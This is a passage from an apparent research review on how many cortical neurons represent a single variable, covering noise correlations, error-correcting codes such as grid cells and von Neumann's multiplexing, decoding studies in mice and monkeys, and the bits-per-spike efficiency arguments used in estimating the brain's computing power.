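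The coordination is hard to detect because the correlations between pairs of neurons can be very small. By the formula for correlated neurons, the variance of the mean falls to zero if every pair has a noise correlation of −1/(N − 1), which is about −0.01 for 100 neurons. In their simulations, Boerlin and colleagues found no noise correlation above 0.001. They also found that the error of an estimate from a small sample of the neurons falls as 1/√N, as it would for independent cells. A difference from independent cells appeared only when the sample included about a tenth of the population. Combining spikes from separate trials, as experimenters do when they record neurons one at a time, removed the advantage.

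The gain also depends on how strongly the neurons inhibit one another. Kadmon, Timcheck and Ganguli (2020), in *Predictive coding in balanced neural networks with noise, chaos and delays*, analysed a simpler model in which each neuron has a continuous firing rate and its own added noise. By their formula, the error falls as 1/N if the strength of the inhibitory feedback grows as N, and as 1/N^(3/4) if it grows only as √N. Leaving out constants, the error for 100 neurons is 10 per cent with weak feedback, 3.2 per cent with feedback that grows as √N and 1 per cent with feedback that grows as N.

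Delays are a more serious problem. Since the voltages rise almost together, other neurons may also cross the threshold before the inhibition from the first spike arrives, making the estimate overshoot. Timcheck, Kadmon and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal noise level for coding with tightly balanced networks of spiking neurons*, found that moderate noise helps by spreading the voltages out, so fewer neurons cross the threshold during the delay. Too much noise makes the first spike come at the wrong time. Without a delay, small amounts of noise only increase the error, though the error still falls as 1/N.

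At the best noise level, one version of their model gives an error of 0.41 per cent for the 100 neurons if the delay is 0.01 milliseconds, and 0.70 per cent if it is 0.1 milliseconds. But a signal between real neighbouring neurons takes much longer, roughly a millisecond, which is as long as the interval between the group's spikes. Adding neurons shortens that interval, so the error probably can't keep falling as 1/N in a large group of real neurons.

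The inhibitory connections also have to match the neurons' inputs closely, and Boerlin and colleagues left open whether real circuits are tuned so finely. In the simplest version of their network, one neuron can excite some cells and inhibit others, which real neurons generally do not do. They showed how to use separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons instead, and Koren, Blanco Malerba and colleagues have since developed a more realistic version in *Efficient coding in biophysically realistic excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks* (2025).

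Coordination also can't remove noise that arrives with the signal. The correlations of around 0.1 recorded in the cortex are far above those in the model. If the neurons are identically tuned, this much shared noise would leave a 32 per cent error, which is much larger than the difference between 7.1 and 0.29 per cent. Coordination would be valuable only if most of the shared variability did not resemble a change in the signal. It would also matter less in very large groups. Chalk, Gutkin and Denève (2016), in *Neural oscillations as a signature of efficient coding*, consider their version of the network most relevant to groups of hundreds of neurons per variable, because with thousands an ordinary average already removes most Poisson noise.

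Nobody has shown that the cortex works this way. But the model undermines Shadlen and Newsome's argument that irregular firing is evidence of averaging. In *Rescuing the spike*, Denève (2013) argues that firing is irregular because many different spike patterns can represent the same value equally well. A computer could store that value as one number whether the neurons are averaged or coordinated, but if they are coordinated, the need for accuracy can't explain why a brain would use 10,000 of them for one variable.

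### Several scales at once

Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex of rats and other mammals, fire whenever the animal reaches one of many places regularly spaced in a hexagonal pattern across the floor. The spacing differs between groups of cells. A group with a spacing of 50 centimetres indicates where the animal is within a 50-centimetre cycle, but not which cycle it is in.

In one dimension, such groups work like dials. In a corridor marked in metres, one dial might return to zero every 9 metres and another every 10. At 47 metres they read 2 and 7, and no other position from 0 to 89 gives that pair of readings. Two dials that each distinguish about ten positions can therefore distinguish 90 together. A third dial that repeats every 11 metres raises the number to 990.

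If each dial takes 100 neurons and the cycle lengths have no common factor, 300 neurons can distinguish 990 positions, and every further 100 neurons multiply that number by about ten. A population that relies on averaging needs a hundred times as many neurons to become ten times as precise. Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008) analysed the capacity of grid cells in these terms in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*. Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2012) showed that the precision of codes with nested scales can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even when they are noisy. Wei and colleagues (2015) compare the scales to the digits of a decimal number, except that the ratio between neighbouring scales is related to Euler's number instead of being ten.

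Using every combination of readings makes the code fragile. If noise shifts the first dial from 2 to 3 while the animal is at 47 metres, the dials read 3 and 7, which is the combination for 57 metres. A one-metre error on one dial therefore causes a ten-metre error in the estimated position.

The remedy is to leave most combinations of readings unused. Suppose the corridor is 20 metres long and the animal is at 12 metres, where the first two dials should read 3 and 2. If the first dial slips to 4, the readings match 22 metres, which is outside the corridor, so there must be an error. Within the corridor, only the correct readings for 12 and 13 metres differ from these by one step on one dial, so the estimate is at most one metre out. The third dial should read 1 at 12 metres and 2 at 13, so if it reads 1, the animal is at 12 metres.

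Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) described grid cells as an error-correcting code of this kind in *Grid cells generate an analog error-correcting code for singularly precise neural computation*. The extra dials are redundant because fewer would be enough to specify the position, but no dial is a copy of another. An experimenter who looked for neurons with matching responses would miss the redundancy between dials, and one who counted all the neurons that respond to position might conclude that the brain was averaging over them.

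The code does not protect against errors in the brain's estimate of how far the animal has walked, because these move all the dials together to the combination for a different place. In an experiment summarised in Neuroscience News' *Grid Cells Help Mice Mentally Map Their Location in the Dark* (2015), grid cells accumulated errors as the animal moved, and encounters with the walls of its enclosure corrected them. Adding dials wouldn't remove this drift because, like information-limiting noise, it looks the same as a real change in position.

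### Correcting errors during a computation

Neurons add new noise at every step of a computation. If each of D successive steps averages over N independent neurons, each with an error variance of s², the final error has a variance of Ds²/N. If each neuron fires once on average in the time available, an error of 1 per cent requires 10,000 neurons for a single step, but a million neurons per step for 100 steps. A network that corrects errors at each step can avoid this growth, and Sreenivasan and Fiete found that strong error correction greatly improves estimates that a network makes repeatedly while noise accumulates.

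Von Neumann (1952) studied the problem for yes-or-no signals in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956. His first method runs three copies of a network and takes the majority result. But the component that finds the majority can fail too, and so can any component that checks it. Von Neumann's solution triples the number of components again with each step in the computation, so 160 steps require about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many components.

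His second method, multiplexing, avoids this because the signal never leaves its bundle of lines. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its lines are active and "no" if at most 7 per cent are. Each operation has two stages. In the first, many components work in parallel, each on one line from every input bundle. If 7 per cent of the lines in each of two input bundles are wrong, as many as 14 per cent of the output lines may be wrong. The second stage restores the signal. In the simplest version, it shuffles the lines, and each of a new set of components takes the majority of three. If a fraction a of the lines is wrong, the majority is wrong with probability 3a² − 2a³, which reduces 14 per cent to about 5. Without shuffling, errors on neighbouring lines could stay together and outvote the correct signal.

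The components have to be fairly reliable to begin with. For the type that von Neumann analysed most fully, the failure rate must be below about 1.07 per cent. If each component fails 0.5 per cent of the time, an operation on bundles of 1,000 lines fails about 3 per cent of the time. With 5,000 lines it fails a few times in a million, and with 20,000 it fails less than once in 10¹⁸. Each line requires three components, so a bundle of 20,000 lines gives the 60,000-to-1 redundancy that Shannon quoted.

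Von Neumann then applied these figures to the brain. He assumed 10¹³ basic components, counting parts of neurons separately, each active ten times a second, and allowed one serious error in 10,000 years. These assumptions required bundles of about 28,000 lines. He pointed out that if the brain worked this way, the underlying design would have fewer components by the same factor. With fewer components, the required bundle size falls to about 23,000, so his example implies dividing the number of components by more than 20,000.

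Von Neumann did not present this as a finding about the brain. He thought the scheme too rigid because it treated every signal as a yes or a no. A bundle could represent a continuous quantity by the fraction of its lines that are active, but even with 20,000 lines he expected each operation to add an error of around 1 per cent. Such errors would soon ruin a long calculation, but they might be tolerable in a brain, where he guessed that a signal may cross only about ten synapses between the senses and the muscles. Warren McCulloch, in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, recalls that von Neumann was unhappy with his results because they required better neurons than real brains could be expected to have.

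The redundancy a noisy circuit needs grows slowly with the circuit's size. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) credits von Neumann with the argument, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov with the later proof, that a noisy circuit needs more components than a perfect one by a factor proportional to log(N/ε). Here N is the number of components in the perfect circuit and ε is the acceptable probability of a wrong result. If ε is one in a million, enlarging the perfect circuit from a million components to a billion increases this factor by only a quarter.

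Redundancy that grows logarithmically still grows without limit, whereas in communication a fixed amount of redundancy can make errors as rare as desired. *On the Capacity of Noisy Computations* (2011) recounts that Peter Elias's first attempts to find an equivalent for computation gave negative results. Shmuel Winograd and Jack Cowan found one in their 1963 book *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*. They spread each operation over many components and had each component take part in many operations, so the redundancy per operation could stay fixed. The components had to compute more complicated functions of more inputs, and Winograd and Cowan assumed that this would not make them less reliable. McCulloch thought that real neurons might be able to compute any logical function of their inputs, but that doesn't show they could do so without extra errors. If a brain used such a scheme,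 many neurons would respond to any given quantity, but no group of neurons would represent only one variable. Merging the neurons into one number would destroy the other operations they perform.

These results apply to yes-or-no signals, whereas noise in a neuron's firing rate can take any size. In *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022) point out that repetition is much less effective against such noise, because the error falls only with the square root of the number of copies. They built a network that represents each value by a set of dials, as grid cells do, and corrects the readings at every step. They proved that the network can carry out computations of any length with as few errors as desired, provided that each neuron's noise and the failure rate of its synapses are below certain thresholds. The number of neurons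 again grows only in proportion to N log(N/ε).

Zlokapa and colleagues had to repeat each of their ten dials 3,000 times to make the network robust to biological levels of noise. They consider this realistic because they estimate that the brain's grid system has between 1,000 and 10,000 repetitions. The network then tolerates noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 and the failure of 70 per cent of synaptic signals, compared with their estimates of 0.5 and 50 per cent for real neurons. Fewer repetitions might therefore be enough, and a better design might need fewer still. But this is the most developed example of an efficient code for noisy neurons, and it still uses tens of thousands of cells for one value, as many as von Neumann's bundles, although its components are far less reliable than his. The network also needs more neurons to read the dials, including one for each value that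 the dials can represent.

The proof assumes that every neuron's noise is independent. If the 3,000 repetitions of a dial had a noise correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to only about ten independent ones, and the network might no longer be below the threshold. Zlokapa and colleagues say that only experiments can establish whether the brain computes in this way. Still, a long, reliable computation does not necessarily require the enormous populations that averaging would need. If the network only averages, going from one step to 100 multiplies the neurons needed at each step by 100. With error correction and a permitted failure rate of one in a million, the logarithmic factor grows by about a third.

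## How many neurons carry one variable in recorded brains

Only recordings can show how many of a brain's neurons share a variable, whichever code the brain uses. An experimenter typically shows an animal the same few stimuli hundreds of times, records as many neurons as possible at once, and trains a decoder, a program that estimates the stimulus from the neurons' responses. The experimenter then measures how much the estimate improves as the decoder receives responses from more neurons. If it soon stops improving, a small part of the population contains nearly all the information about that stimulus.

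Most of the large recordings come from the mouse primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Experimenters make the neurons produce a protein that glows when the cell spikes, and film the glow through a microscope. This method records hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, but it measures spikes less exactly than an electrode does.

### Where the information levels off

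Kafashan and colleagues showed mice faint stripes that drifted for half a second in one of eight directions, 45 degrees apart. They recorded between 273 and 386 neurons at a time, in 16 sessions with four mice. On average, 18 per cent of the neurons responded to the direction of drift and 48 per cent only to the angle of the stripes. The remaining third had no clear preference, but the researchers kept them in the analysis because a neuron that carries no information about the stimulus on its own can still help a decoder subtract noise that it shares with other neurons.

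Their linear decoder multiplied each response by a fixed weight and added the results. The Fisher information it extracted grew more slowly than the number of neurons. When the researchers shuffled the trials to remove the shared noise, the information grew in proportion to the number of neurons. In one typical session, the recorded neurons were enough to distinguish two directions about 15 degrees apart 80 per cent of the time.

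To estimate what a larger population would contain, they fitted the formula for a shared error. If each neuron adds an amount a of information on average, and M is the ceiling, then

1/I = 1/(aN) + 1/M

A graph of 1/I against 1/N is therefore a straight line, and its intercept at 1/N = 0 corresponds to an infinitely large population. Without a ceiling on I, the intercept would be zero, but in every session it was clearly above zero.

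The formula also gives the number of neurons needed to reach any share of the ceiling. Reaching half takes M/a neurons, and reaching 95 per cent takes 19 times as many. Kafashan and colleagues estimate that 95 per cent takes tens of thousands of neurons, and they settle on a cautious figure of 48,000. Estimates of the number of neurons in mouse V1 range from 283,000 to 655,500, so between 7 and 17 per cent of them would be enough. But the stripes covered only part of the mouse's field of view. V1 has between one and ten times as many neurons responding to that part as are needed to reach 95 per cent.

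The number of neurons needed depends heavily on the choice of 95 per cent. If 95 per cent of the information takes 48,000 neurons, half takes only about 2,500, and 99 per cent takes 250,000. An estimate based on half the information has a typical error 41 per cent larger than the minimum, which might be good enough for most purposes.

Oleg Rumyantsev and colleagues at Stanford University (2020) recorded more neurons and found an earlier plateau. They built a microscope that scans a patch of cortex two millimetres wide, and used it to record up to 2,191 neurons at once in the visual cortex of five mice. The mice saw moving stripes tilted 30 degrees to one side or the other, between 217 and 332 times each. Shared noise clearly limited the information in groups of 800 to 1,300 neurons. They fitted a formula of the same form as Kafashan and colleagues' and estimated that around 500 neurons carry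 half the maximum information, which implies that about 9,000 would carry 95 per cent. They got similar values with stripes tilted only 6 degrees either way.

Surya Ganguli, one of the Stanford researchers, told Medical Xpress (2020) that the best possible sensory prosthesis might need to connect to only about 1,000 neuron-like elements, because more might not improve it. By the fitted formula, however, 1,000 neurons provide two thirds of the available information and 2,000 provide four fifths, so doubling the number would still reduce the error by about 9 per cent.

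The Stanford recordings also support the theory that noise limits the information neurons carry only when it resembles the signal. The largest shared fluctuation in the neurons' activity did not resemble their response to a change in the stripes, so it did not limit the information. The fluctuations that did were about ten times smaller. Pairs of neurons with similar preferences had almost the same spread of noise correlations as pairs with opposite preferences, so an experimenter who looked only at pairs would probably have missed the limiting fluctuations.

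The pattern also appears outside the visual system, in the prefrontal cortex of macaque monkeys. Bartolo and colleagues (2020) recorded more than 500 neurons at once in two monkeys and decoded the direction of the animals' eye movements. Noise correlations averaged about 0.001, yet information grew much more slowly than the number of neurons. If the neurons were identical and had a correlation of 0.001, it would take 1,000 of them to carry half the maximum information and 19,000 to carry 95 per cent. The monkey result rests on just two directions of movement, but Kafashan and colleagues describe it as comparable to theirs.

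Correlations that may limit information also appear in monkeys making visual decisions. Smith and Parker (2021), in *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*, recorded from V1 and the later visual area V4 while macaques judged depth from the difference between the two eyes' images. Within each area, neurons with similar depth preferences shared more noise over periods of 20 to 30 milliseconds. Changes in these correlations just before the monkey responded were associated with changes in its accuracy. This links the shared noise to behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of a ceiling than a curve that levels off, because noise shared by similar neurons need not limit a varied population.

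Sometimes a decoder's accuracy levels off because the test is too easy. In *Asymmetric distribution of color-opponent response types across mouse visual cortex*, a decoder that had to tell light from dark stopped improving at about 1,000 neurons. It was already right more than 99 per cent of the time, so its score could barely rise. More neurons might have helped with a harder test.

### Fifty thousand neurons and a third of a degree

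In a harder test, Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice looking at black and white stripes at random angles (Janelia Research Campus, *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups*, 2021). Single neurons responded very differently from one presentation to the next, but by pooling them into groups that behaved consistently, the researchers could distinguish angles only 0.3 degrees apart.

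That is about a hundred times finer than mice manage in behavioural tests, though the ratio depends on the test. Kafashan and colleagues cite thresholds for mice ranging from 6.6 degrees to 30–40 degrees, and the neurons are about 20 times better than the lowest of these. Either way, Stringer concludes that information about the image reaches the visual cortex and that the mouse loses it later. The Stanford group had instead found a ceiling consistent with how well mice see.

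Pachitariu suspects that the other studies found coarser limits because they recorded fewer neurons and used fewer stimuli. But the number of neurons can't be the whole explanation. The roughly 330 neurons that Kafashan and colleagues recorded had a threshold of about 15 degrees. If their noise were independent, the threshold would shrink with the square root of the number of neurons, and reaching 0.3 degrees would take about 850,000 neurons, more than V1 contains. For 50,000 neurons to reach 0.3 degrees, each would have to provide about 17 times as much information as one of those 330.

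The two ceilings on information are also far apart. If 2,500 neurons carry half the maximum information, Kafashan and colleagues' recordings captured about 12 per cent of it, and an unlimited population would have a threshold of around 5 degrees, compared with 0.3 degrees in the other study. Information is inversely proportional to the square of the threshold, so the ceilings differ by a factor of nearly 300. The groups may have defined the threshold slightly differently, but that would explain very little of the difference.

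### What could explain the disagreement

Much of the difference in precision probably comes from the stimuli. Kafashan and colleagues used stripes with only 10 per cent contrast, and noise in the eye matters more when the image is faint. When they raised the contrast to 25 per cent in a second experiment, the ceiling rose in three of the four sessions in which the recorded neurons had clearly improved, in some cases about threefold. Black and white stripes have much more contrast than that. The spacing of the stimuli matters too. A linear decoder extracts less information per degree from directions 45 degrees apart than from close ones, because angles are circular and neurons do not respond to them linearly.

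All these experiments show the same stripes at every repetition, so any error that the neurons share must arise in the eye or the brain. Outside the laboratory, an animal may be looking at something that is moving behind leaves or half hidden in fog. This adds an error before the light reaches the eye, and all the neurons share it. The useful precision of a population in ordinary life may therefore be well below the precision measured with clean stripes.

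Better stimuli do not necessarily make many more neurons useful. Higher contrast raises both the information in each neuron and the ceiling on total information, and the number of neurons needed depends on the ratio of the two. Kafashan and colleagues found that this number grows as the ceiling to the power of 0.28, so a ceiling three times as high would need about 36 per cent more neurons. If the same rule held for a ceiling 300 times as high, which is a bold assumption, the number would rise about fivefold. That would fit Kafashan and colleagues' reading of an early version of the Stringer data, from about 20,000 neurons. They think information levels off in those data, but at a larger population than in their own recordings.

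Kafashan and colleagues also suggest that slow scanning exaggerated the difference. Stringer and colleagues scanned each neuron three times a second, compared with 30 times in Kafashan's experiment, and a slower scan adds error to each neuron's measured response. This error is independent for each neuron, so it averages out in a large group. It lowers a without changing M. If measurement error halves the information in each neuron's measured response, twice as many neurons are needed to reach the same share of the ceiling. The same problem affects every recording of this type, so Kafashan and colleagues regard their own figures as upper limits.

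Having too few trials distorts the results in the other direction. A decoder with 2,000 neurons has 2,000 weights to set, and if it learns them from 300 trials, it will partly fit noise specific to those trials. Adding neurons makes this overfitting worse, so performance on new trials can level off even while the information in the neurons keeps growing. Kafashan and colleagues avoided this by repeating each direction at least as many times as they had neurons. The Stanford group had far fewer trials than neurons, so they first reduced each recording to the five patterns of activity that best separated the two stimuli. When they tested this method on simulated neurons whose information had no ceiling, it did not produce a false ceiling.

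The choice of decoder can create a plateau too. Mendels and Shamir (2018), in *Relating the Structure of Noise Correlations in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, compared two decoders on recordings of 23 to 129 neurons from the V1 of anaesthetised monkeys. The simpler one, the population vector, averages the neurons' preferred angles, weighted by how strongly each neuron responds, and ignores correlations. The other, the optimal linear estimator, sets its weights to cancel as much shared noise as possible. The noise had several patterns, each of which spread over most of the neurons and grew in proportion to population size. These patterns limited the accuracy of the population vector but not of the optimal estimator.

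Mendels and Shamir's comparison used at most 77 neurons with clear preferences, too few to rule out a ceiling on information in monkeys. If information reached half its ceiling at 2,500 neurons, a group of 77 would lose only 3 per cent of its information to the ceiling, too little to notice. The result does show that a brain might get less information from its neurons than an experimenter can. An optimal estimator needs finely adjusted weights, and Mendels and Shamir point out that attention reduces noise correlations, which would be strange if the brain's decoder already cancelled them.

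Kafashan and colleagues' estimate of 48,000 neurons is also an extrapolation to a population more than 120 times as large as any they recorded. Information can seem to level off as neurons are added and then grow steadily again, as in the earlier example of neurons with varied tuning slopes. Kafashan and colleagues think this is unlikely in V1 but cannot rule it out. To measure the noise directly, an experimenter would need to repeat each direction about as many times as there are neurons. At their rate of one presentation a second, 48,000 repetitions would take about 13 hours for each direction and over 100 hours for all eight.

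Whether precision has a ceiling is still an open question, though Moosavi and colleagues (2026) infer that it has none. The dispute matters less for the computing estimate than it might seem. Stripes look the same after half a turn, which contains 600 steps of 0.3 degrees, and ten bits are enough to number them all. Even the most precise population recorded therefore holds no more information about the stripes' angle than a computer could store in a ten-bit number.

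### Matching the animal's performance

A different way to count is to estimate how many neurons it would take to match the animal's performance. This number can be much smaller, because animals often perform worse than their neurons would allow.

Sriram, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination*, trained mice to report whether stripes leaned 45 degrees to the left or to the right. The mice's accuracy stopped improving once the stripes stayed on the screen for about 100 milliseconds, at about 80 per cent for full contrast and 70 per cent for low contrast. Suppressing V1 with light made the mice less accurate, so the task depends on that area.

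The researchers then used electrodes to record the responses of V1 neurons to equally brief stripes, mostly in mice that had not learned the task. They recorded 2,373 units, of which 978 were clearly single neurons and the rest each combined signals from a few neurons. Even at full contrast, the average unit fired on fewer than 20 per cent of trials. The best unit predicted the tilt correctly 64 per cent of the time, and most did no better than guessing. Only about one unit in ten was "consistent", meaning that it helped a decoder whichever trials the decoder learned from. These consistent units predicted the tilt correctly 55 per cent of the time on average.

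Sriram and colleagues could record at most 54 units at once, so they simulated larger groups. They drew consistent units at random, generated each unit's responses from its own recording, and added units until the group did as well as the average mouse. This took a median of 68 units at low contrast and 88 at high contrast, or about 75 overall.

The square-root rule gives a similar answer. For a unit that is right 55 per cent of the time, the difference between its responses to the two tilts is about a quarter of the size of its noise. To be right 80 per cent of the time, a group needs a difference 6.7 times as large relative to its noise, which takes about 45 independent units.

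But the simulated units were independent by construction. If their noise had a correlation of 0.1 of the harmful kind, a group of any size would be no more accurate than ten independent units, and would never be right more than about 65 per cent of the time. Sriram and colleagues found that shuffling the trials made no difference in their real recordings, but they could test this only in groups of up to about 50 units, too few to reveal the limit that weak correlations would put on accuracy. They say a proper test would require recording about 750 neurons simultaneously, enough to include 75 consistent ones.

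The estimate also depends on why mice make mistakes. If a mouse sees the tilt correctly but licks the wrong spout out of impatience, its score understates its visual signal, and matching that signal would take more neurons than matching the score. Viewing time also affects the estimate. When the stripes stayed on for two seconds, a few single units did better than the mouse.

Sriram and colleagues put the number of neurons in V1 at about a million on each side of the brain, so 75 neurons are less than 0.01 per cent of them and 750 are less than 0.1 per cent. With the lower counts that Kafashan and colleagues use, 750 would be up to 0.3 per cent.

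Researchers can also detect redundancy without a large recording by measuring how individual neurons relate to behaviour. A choice correlation measures how strongly a neuron's random fluctuations correlate with the animal's decisions when the stimulus stays the same. Kafashan and colleagues explain that if a brain reads its neurons as well as possible, each neuron's choice correlation should equal the whole population's threshold divided by that neuron's own threshold.

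If a population has 10,000 equally good and independent neurons, its threshold is a hundredth of a single neuron's, so each neuron's choice correlation should be only 0.01. A choice correlation of 0.3 would mean that the population is only about three times as precise as a single neuron, which is as precise as 11 independent neurons would be. If the population actually contains thousands, nearly all of them must carry information that the others already carry.

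*How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?* (Pitkow et al., 2015) applied this reasoning to macaques that judged which way they were moving, partly using the vestibular system, the inner ear's sense of balance. In the brainstem and cerebellar areas that receive vestibular signals, and in one cortical area, the choice correlations were consistent with neurons that share information-limiting noise and a brain that reads them nearly optimally. The correlations were particularly large in another cortical area, the ventral intraparietal cortex, even though it does not seem to influence the decision. A large choice correlation is therefore a sign that a neuron shares the information behind the decision, but it does not show that the animal uses that neuron.

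Redundancy is easy to understand here because the input comes from so few neurons. Xaq Pitkow told Medical Xpress (2015) that the vestibular sensors contain only about 6,000 neurons, and that even these may be redundant, in which case the neurons that receive their signals are redundant too. He and his colleagues did not study what the extra neurons are for.

Choice correlations seem to be lower in mouse vision. If it takes 2,500 average V1 neurons to reach half the ceiling, each should have a choice correlation of about 0.02. Kafashan and colleagues note that fewer than 7 per cent of V1 neurons in monkeys had detectable choice correlations. A group of neurons that carries balance may therefore be much more redundant than a group of the same size in V1, and a single discount for the whole brain would hide that difference.

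### Overlap in the retina

All these experiments measure information about one thing the experimenter varied. Puchalla and colleagues (2005) came closer to measuring the total information. They showed salamander retinas both artificial patterns and natural scenes, and recorded from the ganglion cells, which send the eye's signals to the brain. For each pair of cells, they compared the information in both cells' signals combined to the sum of the information in each cell's signals alone.

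Neighbouring cells shared only a moderate amount of information, but sharing was detectable between cells up to half a millimetre apart, so each cell shared some information with many others. Puchalla and colleagues estimated that the population represents visual information roughly ten times over.

This is the most direct measurement of redundancy available, and it is far below the thousands that the work on V1 might suggest. It may not apply elsewhere, because the optic nerve is a bottleneck where an animal has good reason to save fibres, while the cortex has many more cells to spare. The estimate also comes from adding up pairs of cells, which can miss information that appears only when a decoder reads many cells together. Each cell overlaps a little with many neighbours, so nine cells in ten are not copies of the tenth, and removing any of them would blur a slightly different part of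 the picture.

### Why none of these numbers is a discount

Dividing the number of neurons in V1 by the number needed for one variable is a poor way to estimate how many variables V1 carries. The result is about 10 using half a million neurons and 48,000 for the direction of drift, but about 13,000 using a million neurons and 75 for the tilt of the stripes. The results differ so much mainly because a mouse shown stripes for a tenth of a second does not see them very well, and how well it sees them is not a measure of how many copies of the tilt its brain contains.

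The deeper problem is that neurons can share several variables without any duplication. Suppose one neuron responds to the sum of two quantities, x + y, and another to their difference, x − y. Adding the two responses gives 2x, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2y. An experimenter who varied only x, or only y, would find two neurons carrying one variable. But the pair carries two, and a computer that replaced the pair with a single number would lose one of them.

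Real V1 neurons respond to the position, width and contrast of the stripes as well as to their direction, and their responses change when the mouse runs. If 48,000 neurons carried a thousand variables, with each neuron responding to several of them, there would be 48 neurons per variable, but reading any one variable well would still take all 48,000.

Kafashan and colleagues found signs of this spreading even within a single variable. When they picked the neurons that best distinguished one pair of directions, about 30 per cent of the neurons provided 90 per cent of the recorded information about that pair. The same neurons provided only about 55 per cent of the information about the next pair. A group chosen to work well for all directions was no smaller than one chosen at random. They expect natural scenes to require no fewer neurons, because although each scene excites fewer neurons than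 stripes do, a wide range of scenes needs more neurons overall.

The number of neurons that are enough to read a variable also differs from the number that carry it. Most of the V1 neurons in these recordings contained some information about direction, including many that no decoder needed. A program that merged the neurons into one variable would have to replace everything that all of them do, but the recordings can only be used to estimate how many are enough to read the variable the experimenter chose.

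The table lists the numbers that the studies give or imply. The figures for half the information, and the Stanford figure for 95 per cent, follow from formulas the researchers fitted.

| Study | Animal and area | Neurons recorded together | What the decoder or animal judged | Neurons implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kafashan and colleagues | Mouse V1 | 273–386 | Direction of faint drifting stripes | About 2,500 for half the information, 48,000 for 95% |
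| Rumyantsev and colleagues | Mouse visual cortex | Up to 2,191 | Which of two tilts | About 500 for half, 9,000 for 95% |
| Bartolo and colleagues | Macaque prefrontal cortex | More than 500 | Direction of eye movement | Comparable to Kafashan and colleagues' estimate |
| Stringer and colleagues (Janelia Research Campus) | Mouse visual cortex | Up to 50,000 | Angle of black and white stripes | More than Kafashan and colleagues' estimate |
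| Sriram and colleagues | Mouse V1 | 2–54 | Which of two tilts, shown briefly | About 75 consistent neurons, or 750 of all kinds, to match the mouse |
| Pitkow et al. | Macaque vestibular areas | Not needed for the method | Direction of the animal's own movement | No number, but most neurons share the same information |
| Puchalla and colleagues | Salamander retina | Analysed in pairs | Whole patterns and natural scenes | About tenfold overlap |

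## Whether neurons are noisy and duplicated at all

The usual case for a large discount assumes that single neurons are unreliable and that the brain therefore uses many of them to represent each quantity. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, has argued both for and against this. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he told Carlsmith in 2019 that the brain's solutions are in some cases terribly inefficient. He said that synapses, unlike silicon, are noisy, and that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons for one variable, probably because a single neuron can't represent it robustly.

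People think and act at only about 10 bits per second, yet have billions of neurons. One possible explanation is that neurons are so noisy, or so often duplicated, that even simple operations take enormous numbers of them. In the 2024 preprint of *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, which *Neuron* published in January 2025, Zheng and Meister write that neither explanation "seems plausible".

Meister's view changed less than this suggests. In 2019 he already thought that human tasks involve only 10 to 40 bits of information per second. In 2024 he and Zheng still accepted that random events in a neuron's membrane and synapses may limit how much it can transmit, but they denied that noise or duplication can explain the number of neurons. If they are right, the brain may still have far more neurons than its tasks require, but replacing groups of copies with single numbers would not be the way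 to save computation.

### The information in a spike

Zheng and Meister's main evidence against noise is that neurons transmit about two bits of information per spike, in many species and over a wide range of firing rates. Researchers calculate such figures by measuring how much a neuron's output varies across all stimuli, then subtracting the variation that remains when they repeat the same stimulus.

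Averaging uses spikes far less efficiently. In the earlier example, 10,000 neurons fired 10,000 spikes in 100 milliseconds to represent one quantity to within 1 per cent. That precision takes about seven bits, so each spike carried less than a thousandth of a bit. Neurons that can carry two bits per spike would need only four spikes, so a brain that averaged over thousands of them would waste nearly all of their capacity.

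But a neuron that conveys two bits per spike could still be very noisy. If a neuron fires once a second on average and its spike timing is precise to 10 milliseconds, each spike could carry about eight bits, because spikes are rare and precisely timed. Noise could destroy three quarters of that information and still leave two bits.

At two bits per spike, a neuron that fires once per second transmits only 0.2 bits in 100 milliseconds. Sending seven bits in that time would take 35 such neurons, even if their information didn't overlap. At Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per second, it would take about 220. These neurons would not be copies, since each would supply a different part of the message. But a computer could store the whole message as one number, so some discount to estimates of the brain's computing power might still be justified even if neurons were as efficient as Zheng and Meister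 believe.

They add that a single optic nerve fibre can signal the arrival of its preferred visual feature to within a millisecond. This is good evidence that neurons are not inherently imprecise, but weaker evidence about the cortex, where, according to Shadlen and Newsome, the timing of firing is much harder to predict.

### One neuron and the whole monkey

Zheng and Meister's evidence from the cortex is that a single neuron can distinguish two stimuli as precisely as the monkey can. This finding led Zohary and colleagues to look for shared noise. Newsome, Britten and Movshon (1989) first reported it in *Neuronal correlates of a perceptual decision*, and Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992) described the experiments in full in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*.

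Three macaques watched a patch of moving dots for two seconds, then looked towards one of two lights to report the direction. During the task, an electrode recorded a neuron in area MT. The researchers fitted the display to each neuron, placing the patch where the neuron responded and choosing its preferred speed. The dots moved either in the neuron's preferred direction or the opposite direction. A monkey's threshold was the percentage of dots that had to move together for it to be right 82 per cent of the time.

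To calculate a neuron's threshold, the researchers compared its spike counts for the two directions. They treated its responses to the direction it did not prefer as those of an imaginary "antineuron" with the reverse preference, and assumed that the decision goes to whichever fires more. In one session the neuron's threshold was 4.4 per cent and the monkey's was 6.1 per cent. Across 216 neurons, neuronal thresholds averaged 1.19 times the monkey's, but the ratio varied widely. One neuron had a threshold of 4.7 per cent when the monkey's was 13 per cent, and another had a threshold of 14.8 per cent when the monkey's was 3.7 per cent.

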